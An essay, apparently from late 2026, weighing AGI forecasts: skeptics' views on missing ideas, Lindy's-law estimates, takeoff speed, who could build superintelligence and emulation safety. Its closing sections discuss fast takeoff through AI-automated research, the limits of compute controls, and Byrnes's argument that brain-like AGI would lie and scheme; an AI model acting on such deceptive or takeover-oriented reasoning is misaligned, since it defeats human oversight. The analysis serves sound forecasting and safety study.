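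Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the forecasters' dates are too early. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody deliberately slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. METR's study changed his mind only a little, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar progress for months. He also warns that when progress speeds up further progress, a small error in the estimated acceleration can shift the forecast date a lot.

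## What happens to the date if present methods are not enough?

The forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 assume that language models can reach that level. Several well-known AI scientists think they can't. If these scientists are right, the date depends on when somebody finds the missing idea and how long it takes to build on it.

### What the skeptics think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Meta to build AI that has a world model. A world model predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the surroundings. A machine with a world model could plan in unfamiliar situations by trying out sequences of actions in the model until one led to the goal.

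In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains why he doubts that predicting words will produce such a model. A language model can give a probability for every possible next word because the number of words is limited. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and much of the detail in a frame cannot be predicted from earlier frames. LeCun therefore wants programs to predict a simplified description of the scene. Physicists similarly predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature without tracking each molecule's position.

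His design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network learns to simplify what the camera records, and a second network learns to predict the next simplified state. The main difficulty is that the first network may produce the same simplified state for every input, which makes the second network's predictions always correct but useless.

LeCun also objects that a pure language model writes one word after another without searching for the best answer. Some newer systems generate many answers and use a second network to choose among them. He accepts that this is a primitive kind of search, but does not count such systems as pure language models. The ceiling he claims still covers present methods as a whole, because he also rejects the plan of adding synthetic data, human trainers and new forms of reinforcement learning. In *EP20* (2025) of the podcast The Information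 Bottleneck, he said this plan is "just never going to work".

He supports it with a comparison of data, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported on November 30:

- Nearly all public text on the internet is 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At 3 bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At 2 megabytes a second, the child's eyes have sent about 115 terabytes to the brain.

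LeCun rounds both to 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The calculation shows that text is a small part of what people take in, but not that the rest is necessary. Byrnes's objection about people born blind applies here too. A limit on text also need not be a limit on present methods, since developers train models on images and video as well.

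Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, thinks neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules, like those of algebra or an ordinary computer program. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, stresses learning continually from experience, which a model with fixed weights does not do.

Sutton has put the chance of human-level AI at about 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. Sarma and colleagues quote a post from October 2024 in which LeCun wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though it could take much longer. At a World Economic Forum discussion while he was still at Meta, LeCun said he expected something new to emerge within three to five years. According to Fortune (2025), he has said that world models may take about a decade to mature. Marcus gives no date in his latest posts on AI and mathematics.

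A decade from 2025 is 2035. Demis Hassabis, whose company Google DeepMind builds some of the leading language models, gave a range that includes that year when he said at Davos in January 2026 that human-level AI was five to ten years away (Fortune, 2026). At the same meeting, LeCun insisted that language models would never get there. The two men disagree far more about how human-level AI will be built than about when it will arrive.

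### What the results of 2026 rule out

The claim that language models will never reach human level can't be disproved until one does. Skeptics have also made more specific claims, some of which now look wrong.

Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. One reason was that AI agents mostly failed at practical work. Bouchard did not expect them to improve rapidly, because there is no large collection of examples of such work, as there is of text. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the month of Bouchard's post, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Agents still fail on most projects, but Bouchard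 was wrong to predict slow progress.

Bouchard also suggested a test on which language models would stay near zero: playing video games they had never seen. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a similar test that puts the player in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. At launch, people could solve all of them, and the best models scored under 1%. By November, according to Mowshowitz's reviews of the new models, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. With a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100%.

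These scores count against the idea that the models can only repeat answers they have seen. LeCun should take this kind of evidence seriously, because he defines intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without having trained on them, according to Gamble in *AI for the Real World*. But the scores don't show how the models improved. Bouchard cites François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, as observing that companies pay large numbers of people to write training examples that fix particular weaknesses. If developers trained their models on similar games, the models may have learned this type of puzzle without becoming much better at new problems in general.

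A forecaster needs to know how long it would take to fix a weakness in present methods. A weakness that developers can fix in eight months hardly delays AGI, even if the fix is inelegant. A ceiling on present methods would delay AGI only if developers can't fix some weakness that quickly.

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. A computer has checked the proof. Few experts had been confident that anything like this would happen so soon. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of them by 2040, and another quarter gave a 30% chance.

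Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it refutes him. He makes several points:

- Alpöge guided the work for months, and Claude could not have done it alone.
- The proof is 250,000 pages long and has so far produced no new concepts or techniques.
- The work relied on Lean, a symbolic program that checks every logical step, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean over several years.
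- Other fields, such as medicine, business and robotics, have nothing comparable to check an AI's answers.

He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997, which did not lead to much else.

The point about human guidance applies to this proof but not to all recent AI mathematics. In October, OpenAI released solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that its model had attempted about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt. The success rate of about 9% is low, but hardly any of the successes can be due to a mathematician steering the model. Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the system could be a real step toward AGI or merely a clever use of Lean and synthetic data, and that OpenAI had published too little for anyone to tell.

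The comparison with Deep Blue is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while models in the same family as the one Alpöge used also complete freelance projects and play unfamiliar games. Marcus's point about verification is stronger, since neither mathematical result shows how fast AI improves where a computer can't check its answers.

If a language model that works with a symbolic checker such as Lean counts as the hybrid he has long called for, he was right about what was missing. In that case the missing part already exists, so forecasters have no reason to add years for its discovery.

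LeCun had already made an exception for mathematics before the Riemann proof. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he said today's AI only reproduces knowledge that people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports his explanation that predicting the next word works well for predictable sequences such as code and proofs, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. This is a reasonable account of where AI has done best, though it would be more convincing if he had named the exceptions before the models succeeded at them.

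### What they leave open

None of these results bears on LeCun's main example. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports his remark that AI can prove theorems while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. He thinks the hardest step is reaching the level of a dog, and that getting from there to the level of a person is easier. The Remote Labor Index covers only work that can be delivered over the internet, so AI could score high on it while robots remain very clumsy. Whether this affects the date depends on the milestone, because AI would need physical skills to replace most workers but not to replace AI researchers.

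Learning on the job is also untested. A new employee finds out which customers complain, which colleague understands the old database and which of the manager's instructions to take literally. After six months, this knowledge may be worth more than anything on the employee's résumé. A language model can keep notes and reread them, but its weights stay the same. A freelance project has a written brief and ends when the client gets the files, so even a perfect score on the index would not show that an AI could keep improving at one job for six months.

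Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued about how serious this gap is. One pointed out that slow learning would be almost as bad as none. If a person needs to see a task five or ten times, an AI that learns a hundredth as fast needs 500 to 1,000 demonstrations, and no employer would put up with that. Another suspected that AI companies could build models that keep learning but have little reason to. Each customer would need a separate copy, and whatever that copy had learned would be lost when the company released its next model a few months later. If so, the lack of such products is only weak evidence that they are hard to make. Byrnes disagrees because he thinks nobody can turn the training of language models into real continual learning.

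An easier way around the problem is for a company that retrains its models every few months to include records of its own recent work. The models would then learn from experience in large steps instead of day by day. That may be enough for an AI company, which has one workplace and produces a lot of recorded data, but not for the thousands of small firms that would each need their own version.

Finally, the results don't show that AI can come up with an idea that changes a field. Marcus says nobody has yet found a new concept in the Riemann proof. In a paper mentioned by IT之家, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius and that AI needs to build physical intuition in simulated worlds before it writes equations. VentureBeat's otherwise enthusiastic *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also says people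 still set the agenda and supply the first strategies. This limitation matters most if present methods fall short, because somebody would then have to invent their replacement.

Sarma and colleagues suggest watching the first training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both camps expect these models to get better scores, but they disagree about whether the models will also do well on unfamiliar kinds of problems, questions of cause and effect, and long, multi-step tasks. If progress on these stops despite a huge increase in computation, the case for a ceiling will be much stronger.

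### How long until the next big idea?

In May 2026, Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if the skeptics are right that present methods are not enough, AGI would not be in the distant future. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has, and applied it to the period without a major new idea.

If the last comparable advance was t0 years ago, the chance of another within the next t years is

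P = t ÷ (t0 + t).

The formula follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between two advances. There is a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of the gap. In that case at least three quarters of it has passed, so the remaining wait is at most a third of the time already elapsed. The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years ago, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important idea within three years and, by the same reasoning, a 50% chance within nine. There is also a 10% chance that the wait exceeds 81 years.

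Astral Codex Ten applies the rule to the transformer and to deep learning, which it dates to 2010. The other advances on Alexander's list give very different answers:

| Advance as important as | Years ago | By 2029 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason at length (2024) | 2 | 60% | 82% | 92% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 43% | 69% | 86% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 50% | 73% |
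| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 36% | 60% |
| Multilayer neural networks (1967) | 59 | 5% | 13% | 29% |

The argument therefore depends most on the choice of row. Alexander chose his two rows by asking where the skeptics think AI went wrong. LeCun accepts deep learning but not language models, so his view requires an advance about as large as the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which may be a bigger change. Byrnes expects a change so large that the last row may fit his view best, although his own range of 2030 to 2050 is earlier than that row implies.

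Alexander observes that a 25% chance of AGI in three to five years is about as soon as people who believe in language models expect it. But he is comparing the early end of the skeptic's forecast with the middle of the believers' forecast. A skeptic who accepts his formula should still expect a later date than believers do, though not one so late that it's safe to ignore.

The formula also estimates when an important idea will arrive, but that idea may not be the one needed for AGI. If only one such advance in three would supply what is missing, the 25% chance by 2029 falls to about 8%. LeCun says that AI needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", and each might take years. But people often fail to recognize an important idea when it appears. Few outsiders saw in 2017 what the transformer would lead to, so the next advance may already have been published in a paper that hardly anyone has read.

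Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than Lindy's law predicts. Later discoveries in a field tend to be harder, but fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, and he believes the two effects roughly cancel. AI research has recently grown much faster than other fields, and AI systems are starting to contribute to it. If this doubles the speed of the search for new methods, each year counts as two, and the chance of an advance like the transformer rises to 40% by 2029 and 67% by 2035.

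But more AI researchers do not necessarily mean more people looking for alternatives. Alexander himself writes that leading companies won't risk a new approach while larger language models keep getting better, so most of the new researchers are presumably improving the existing one. One exception is LeCun's company, AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion according to Brown University (2026). AI speeds up coding and well-defined experiments, but LeCun expects it to remain something like a diligent research assistant "for a long time", with people deciding what to work on.

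Alexander expects that if progress stalls, the companies will spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already have, and that one of them will restart progress. This is plausible if a good alternative exists by then, but LeCun's experience suggests that one may not. He had been trying for at least ten years to make networks learn by predicting video when the transformer succeeded with text, and he says video turned out to be much harder. A company with a hundred times the computing power might have solved the problem sooner.

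### From an idea to a working system

A new idea also takes time to develop. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks most of that time went into building larger computers, which companies now have, so they could quickly give a new method enough computation to train a network the size of a human brain.

Bouchard thinks that even an idea discovered today could not become AGI within seven years. The post cites a common estimate that the brain performs 10^18 operations per second, which is about the speed of one of the three fastest supercomputers. A large company could afford such a machine, but most researchers with an unproven idea could not. This obstacle depends on the 10^18 figure, which is 1,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. If Carlsmith or Byrnes is right about how much computation the brain does, a researcher could test the idea on one or a few chips.

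Byrnes replied to Bouchard by pointing to the rapid rise of language models after 2018, which he also cites in defense of his own dates. Bouchard answered that language models still weren't AGI after seven years. Even people who expect AGI from them in two to seven more years are implying a total of 9 to 14 years from the first demonstration. The rise of language models shows how much can happen in seven years, but Bouchard is right that it isn't an example of an idea becoming AGI in that time.

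The two also disagreed about Byrnes's claim that a new method could use today's computers, software and experts from the start. Another commenter objected that much of this was specialized for current AI, and that a different method would have its own bottlenecks. General-purpose tools would still carry over, but chips designed to multiply dense grids of numbers would be less useful if the new method worked very differently.

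We can add development time to Alexander's formula by subtracting it from the years available. If development takes d years, the chance of a working system within t years is

P = (t − d) ÷ (t0 + t − d),

and it is zero until d years have passed. For an advance like the transformer, with t0 = 9, the chance of having the idea by 2035 is 50%. If development takes five years, the chance of having the finished system by then is 4 ÷ 13, or 31%. If it takes seven, the chance is 18%. This still assumes that the first such idea is the right one.

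### Combining the two possibilities

Few people are certain whether present methods will be enough. A forecaster who isn't should estimate the probability of AGI under each assumption and weight the two results. If p is the probability that present methods suffice, then

If p is the probability that present methods suffice for AGI, then P(AGI by a given year) = p × P(AGI by that year if they suffice) + (1 − p) × P(AGI by that year if they don't).

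Take an invented example. A forecaster gives a 60% chance that present methods suffice, and a 70% chance of AGI by 2035 if they do. For the other case, the forecaster uses the 31% from above. The result is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 31% = 42% + 12.4% = about 54%.

Changing p alone gives these results:

| Chance that present methods suffice | Chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31% |
| 20% | 39% |
| 40% | 47% |
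| 60% | 54% |
| 80% | 62% |
| 100% | 70% |

Two people who give 20% and 80% chances that present methods suffice have forecasts for 2035 that differ by only 23 percentage points. Their disagreement matters more for earlier dates. Suppose both give a 40% chance of AGI by 2029 if present methods suffice. If a new idea takes five years to develop, it can't lead to AGI by then, so the second part of the formula is zero. Their forecasts are then 8% and 32%, a fourfold difference. If Alexander is right that development would be quick, and it takes only one year, the chance from a new idea is 18% and the forecasts are closer, at about 23% and 36%.

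The formula also shows that a forecast well below 0.1%, such as Bouchard's, requires near certainty about both the ceiling on present methods and the time needed to develop an alternative. Someone who gives present methods a 1% chance of being enough, and a 10% chance of producing AGI by 2032 if they are, already reaches Bouchard's limit of 0.1% before counting any chance of a new idea.

The forecaster should also revise p as time passes. If 2035 arrives without AGI, this counts against present methods, because they had a 70% chance of producing it by then. In the example, the probability that they suffice would fall from 60% to

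(0.6 × 30%) ÷ (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 69%) = about 39%.

Before choosing p, a forecaster has to decide what counts as a present method. A language model that checks its proofs in Lean may count as an extension of today's AI or as Marcus's hybrid. Either choice works if the forecaster uses it in both halves of the formula. Someone who counts hybrids as new ideas but also assumes that new ideas take years to discover will get a date that is too late.

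Expert opinion is of limited help in choosing p. Bouchard writes that around three quarters of AI experts don't think scaling up language models will lead to AGI, but gives neither the number of respondents nor the dates they expect. This doesn't justify setting p to 25%, because an expert who considers something unlikely may still give it a 30% chance, and making language models larger is only part of what developers now do to improve them. Even with p = 25%, the example gives a 41% chance of AGI by 2035, compared with 54% at the original p = 60%.

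## How do these assumptions change the speed of takeoff and who can build superintelligence?

Two people can agree that human-level AI will arrive in 2035 and still disagree about whether superintelligence will follow within a week or a decade. Researchers call the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. Its length depends on how hard the first system is to improve and how much work goes into improving it, and both depend on what kind of system it is.

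Nick Bostrom expressed this as a simple relation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An online reading group's guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, gives it as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that people and AI systems put into making an AI system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to make the system smarter by a given amount. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days.

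Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so we can't use the relation to predict a date, but it shows two ways a takeoff could be fast. The system may be easy to improve, or the AI may do the improving itself, so that the effort grows with its intelligence. In the second case, progress stays steady if recalcitrance grows in proportion to the effort and accelerates if recalcitrance grows more slowly. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be easy to improve, while forecasters who expect superintelligence to come from language models usually assume that AI will do the improving.

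### Brain-like AGI: from impressive to superhuman

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that getting from the first clearly impressive brain-like system to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over zero to two calendar years. Clearly impressive here means something like helping with AI research or opening up a huge new market. By his reading, the same progress takes millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario. At the low end of his range, a single training run would reach both impressive performance and superintelligence, perhaps in the same week.

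Byrnes's main reason is that a brain-like system would have to learn almost from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go, rather than by imitating people, as language models do. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but making it far better than any person took very little more. Byrnes thinks any obstacle that could keep a brain-like AI from superintelligence would already have kept it from doing impressive work.

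Developers could then improve on the brain in obvious ways, by making the network larger and faster, copying it, and merging what the copies learn. If they got stuck, they could look for the missing tricks in about 100,000 neuroscience papers. Byrnes argues that anyone who expects a slow takeoff has to name a bottleneck that allows impressive work but still prevents superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

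Greenblatt replied in the comments that a weaker system would come first, because he thinks early versions would need far more computation than a brain does. He expects someone to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also add imitation, for example by training the program on the best human data with 10^26 FLOP. The program would then become useful earlier and at a lower level of ability, which would lengthen the takeoff.

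He also draws a different lesson from games. Chess and Go programs took many years to get from the level of ordinary players to that of champions. For AlphaZero-type systems, he estimates that ten times the computation improved play by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill. He places a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5. To cover the remaining 5.5, a program would need between

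10^(5.5 ÷ 4) = 24 and 10^(5.5 ÷ 2) = 560

times as much computation. Greenblatt's own range is 30 to 300.

How long such an increase takes depends on how many chips the project starts with. A team that trains its first system on ten chips would need 300 to 3,000, which it could rent. A company that already uses the world's largest cluster would have to wait years for enough new chips, unless it found better algorithms. We therefore can't use the games to settle the dispute unless we know how much computation the first brain-like system needs. Another commenter pointed out that Go is an unusually easy case, because the program gets an exact score for every game and failed experiments cost almost nothing.

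Byrnes accepts that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well. But he thinks that nobody will find it impressive until it does things that language models can't, and that by then it will be nearly finished. He also doubts that imitation would help. In his example, Alice asks Bob what he means when she doesn't understand him, and a brain module that made her repeat his words instead would interfere with her learning. Greenblatt replies that people learn a lot from one another, and that developers only need to find some way to use human data, even if the brain's own algorithm can't.

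Byrnes returned to the subject in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He believes that researchers who adopt a new method quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. If so, a brain-like system would not need years of refinement. He thinks the history of language models weakly supports this view, because their learning algorithms have improved so little since the transformer.

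Byrnes's takeoff is short partly because he measures it from when people first find the new kind of AI impressive. As language models improve, a new kind of AI has to do more to impress people, so it will be closer to superintelligence when they first notice it. The takeoff then looks shorter even if the algorithm took just as long to develop. But the world will also have much more capable AI by then. Byrnes compares language models to the already quite good Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt observes that, by this analogy, language models will have automated a substantial share of human work before the new method overtakes them. I think this is a serious problem for Byrnes's expectation that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's.

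The two forecasts of how long takeoff will last overlap. Greenblatt expects it to take from six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. The forecasts differ more on who will be involved. Greenblatt gives only about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s will go from unimpressive to superintelligent AI in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI.

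### Present methods: AI that does the research

Language models are hard to improve, and each gain may be harder than the last. A fast takeoff is still possible if AI systems increase the research effort faster than the difficulty grows. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, from the essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes a scenario in which hundreds of millions of AGIs work on AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

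Greenblatt works through a similar case in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025). He starts at the point when AI has automated research at one company so fully that removing nearly all the human researchers would slow progress by less than 5%. His median guess is that better algorithms would then multiply effective compute by a million in the first year, equal to about five years of progress at the earlier rate. He assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute allows three times as many copies of the AI and makes each copy 1.25 times as fast and 1.2 standard deviations more able.

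| | At full automation | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Ability in AI research | About the 10th-best person | More than 6 standard deviations above the best person |
| Equivalent number of human workers | 1 million | 4 billion |

The figure of 1.2 standard deviations is rough. It is based partly on exams, where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 after a 10- to 30-fold increase in effective compute. At that rate, the step that took AlphaZero 30 to 300 times more computation would take almost 40,000 times more computation. That step could still happen within a year, but only because a million automated researchers would be working on it.

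A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* thought Bostrom had made a weak case for a fast takeoff. Spare hardware and unread human writing could each give AI only one sudden boost, and both already seemed largely used up, so the case had to depend on a huge increase in effort. This argument is even stronger for language models, which have already trained on much of the existing public text.

Automated researchers would also need chips for their experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest past advances in algorithms took a lot of computation to develop and test, and that researchers could not have just scaled them up from small versions. If this remains true, a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for the same data centers. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute,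 objects more broadly that such scenarios rest on implausible assumptions about growth. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance may rise faster than AI can add effort. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled suggests that AI's effort already matters, but not that it will continue to increase faster than recalcitrance.

This kind of takeoff would at least be visible in advance, because companies pay for their data centers partly by selling each generation of models, so millions of people use the early versions. Lifland and colleagues, who now expect the final stage to begin in 2027, could base that forecast on published measurements of existing models. On Byrnes's view, there may be nothing comparable to measure. A team that needs only a few chips has little reason to sell an early version, and its engineers would gain more by improving the system than by turning it into a product.

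### Emulation: more minds, and faster ones

Engineers who emulate a brain without understanding it can't easily make it smarter, but they can easily copy the emulation. The economist Robin Hanson explores the consequences in *The Age of Em*, where an "em" is an emulated person. Ems can run at different speeds. A "kilo-em" thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person and needs roughly 1,000 times as much hardware as an em running at human speed. Because owners can copy a trained em as soon as they have a computer to run it, Hanson imagines an economy that doubles every month or so, compared with every 23 years at 3% annual growth.

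Each em would still think much like a person, so superintelligence would have to come from running many ems at high speed. Copies of one person might also cooperate unusually well. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms* that competition would favor groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Whoever owned one good scan of a loyal worker could then staff a whole organization with copies.

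How sudden takeoff is depends on whether the hardware or the software arrives last. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines an argument by Moravec and others that cheap hardware will lead to human-level AI before 2060. Many critics think the software will take longer. The paper points out that a late software breakthrough would make the change more abrupt, because chips would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. If computation per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, a 20-year delay would let the same budget run about 400 times as many copies of the AI from the first day. The argument also applies to brain-like AGI. Byrnes expects that when it arrives, the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies at human level and speed.

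There is not yet enough hardware to run many emulations. Each would need about 20,000 H100s, so a data center with a million could run 50. A single kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed, would need 20 million. Running one emulation at human speed would currently cost $50,000 an hour. If computation per dollar keeps improving 1.35- to 1.6-fold a year, that would fall to between $2 and $70 by 2048, around the date of Schons's optimistic forecast, and below 60 cents by 2064, Sandberg's median date, even at the slower rate. Hanson's economy is therefore more plausible if emulation comes late. But Hanson also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive, and this already looks wrong for programming and mathematics.

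### Who could build it, and who could stop them

If superintelligence requires the world's largest data centers, only a few companies and governments can build it. Inspectors can find these sites, and governments can limit the number of chips or the size of training runs. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause or a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. They warn that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A thief would still need enough chips to make full use of either.

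Limits on computation may also slow progress in algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that many past improvements to language models helped more as the models grew. The paper describes this as moderate evidence that limiting only algorithms while data centers keep growing would not work.

Byrnes expects that once the brain's algorithm is known, the actors able to train a superintelligence from scratch will "probably number in the tens of thousands", in many countries. He estimates that each would need about ten H100s for a few weeks. Knowing the location of every giant data center would then help only a little. Governments would have to stop researchers from publishing small experiments that look harmless, which Byrnes considers so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing. He recalls that when the United States restricted the export of an algorithm,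 the algorithm spread anyway, and the restrictions were later struck down as unconstitutional.

He thinks the best remaining chance for a deliberate slowdown is a group that is far ahead, keeps its algorithm secret and uses its lead for careful testing, though this could gain months at best. He argues that a ban on secret AI development would only speed up the takeoff, because everyone would learn the method at once.

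Greenblatt's view leaves governments more time. If the first brain-like system needs 10^27 FLOP, which is 50,000 times Byrnes's estimate, its developers would need about 130,000 H100s for three months, at a cost of some $700 million. Ten chips would be enough after almost ten years if algorithms improved threefold a year, or almost five if they improved tenfold. A limit on large training runs could be useful during that time, though the period could be much shorter if the first systems speed up the research.

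In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander takes a position between the two. He thinks the leading companies could scale up a new method quickly, and he expects it to start roughly where language models stop and improve at the same rate. Anyone might discover the method, but the same few companies would still be the first to use it on a large scale.

An emulation project would be hard to hide at first because it would need tens of thousands of microscopes. But the finished scan would be a file of a few petabytes that someone could copy. After that, inspectors would have to watch for the chips needed to run it, which become easier to obtain every year.

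### What would count as evidence against each view

Byrnes's argument depends on language models never reaching superintelligence. He says, for example, that they will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. In the comments on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, he is also confident that they could not invent technology centuries ahead of ours. A language model that did either would prove him wrong. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, his argument may be tested soon.

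Byrnes's claim about the takeoff is harder to test before a brain-like system exists. He says other areas of machine learning might show a different pattern from language models, and gives image classifiers as an example he had not checked. The AlexNet study that Cotra used implies a gain of about 40-fold in seven years. This looks more like the long series of improvements that Byrnes doubts, although some of the gain came from new network designs.

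Greenblatt counts the enormous investment in AI as evidence against a sudden takeoff, because people who expected gradual progress predicted it and people who expected AI to have little economic effect until just before takeoff did not. He thinks this evidence should shift the odds by about two to one against a sudden takeoff, which would lower a 50% estimate to 33% and a 95% estimate to 90%.

A large jump in ability from one new idea would count against Greenblatt's view. He gives a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, some advance will produce at least two years' worth of progress at once, which he equates with a 400-fold increase in effective compute. Such a jump by a small team with a few dozen chips would be strong evidence for Byrnes's view. The strongest evidence against a takeoff through automated research would be if AI replaced a company's researchers and progress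 still sped up only when the company bought more chips.

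## How do these assumptions change views on whether superintelligence turns out well?

However long takeoff lasts, its outcome depends largely on the superintelligence's goals. An emulation would start with the values of the person whose brain it copies. A brain-like AGI would learn goals that its programmers' reward signal reinforces. A language model picks up human ways of thinking and acting from text, and developers then reshape them with further training. People who expect different kinds of AI therefore disagree about how hard alignment will be and whether work on today's models will help.

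### Would a copied person keep human values?

The Foresight Institute, which runs workshops and awards grants on emulation, makes the simplest case for it, which is that software based directly on a human brain should be aligned with humans because it starts out with a human mind. Nobody would have to define human values or find a training method that instills them. Participants in Foresight's 2023 workshop, chaired by Anders Sandberg, looked for ways to speed up emulation, hoping that trustworthy human software might arrive early enough to reduce the danger from unaligned AGI.

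Even a perfect brain emulation would be only as trustworthy as the person it copied, and nobody knows how anyone would behave if thousands of copies of them controlled the world's most powerful technology. An imperfect copy could be less trustworthy. Sleep loss, common drugs and small genetic differences all change how people think and feel, and an error in the emulation's rules for learning could act like a drug that never wears off. Making an emulation much more intelligent would change it more than any drug does, and its builders might understand those changes less well than changes to an AI they had designed themselves.

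Other people could also misuse a faithful copy. Someone who stole the file could run it in secret and ask it to help build a weapon. Each time it refused, they could restart it from the same moment and try a new lie or threat, and the copy wouldn't remember the earlier attempts.

Supporters often want emulations to do work that requires trusted humans, such as overseeing AI or solving alignment. At about $50,000 an hour, one emulation would cost as much as 250 living researchers at $200 an hour, who are available now. AI may already be superintelligent by the time the first emulation runs. Researchers could also study an emulation as a working example of human values, but studying living people would cost much less. The safety case for emulations is therefore weak unless governments halt other AI development until emulations are finished and copied people can also contribute something to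 safety that living people can't.

Even if emulation came first and went well, someone would probably still build a superintelligent AI of another kind. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that the world would then go through two dangerous transitions, with the riskier one still to come. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to superintelligent AI has a 30% risk of catastrophe and that the transition to emulations has a 10% risk. Emulation first is safer only if the risk of the second transition, r, satisfies

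0.9 × (1 − r) > 0.7,

which means that r must be below about 22%. Emulations would have to reduce the later risk by more than a quarter just to make up for the risk they added. They might manage this if they spent decades of subjective time on alignment, but only if they were cheap and fast enough to do so.

An emulation project could also do harm if it only partly succeeds. Researchers may fail to produce a trustworthy copy of a person but still publish some of the brain's learning rules, which others could use to build AGI. They might also be tempted to fill gaps in a copy with machine learning, which could make it more capable and less human. Foresight acknowledges the worry that this neuroscience could speed up AGI without making it safer, and reports no consensus among researchers. The danger is smaller for projects that only map the brain's wiring.

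### Why Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be ruthless

*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that, unless somebody invents better alignment methods, a brain-like AGI would lie, scheme and care nothing about whether people live or die. Byrnes calls estimates of a 50% or lower chance of AI catastrophe over-optimistic. Yet he agrees with most alignment researchers that today's language models generally seem nice and that this is probably not an act.

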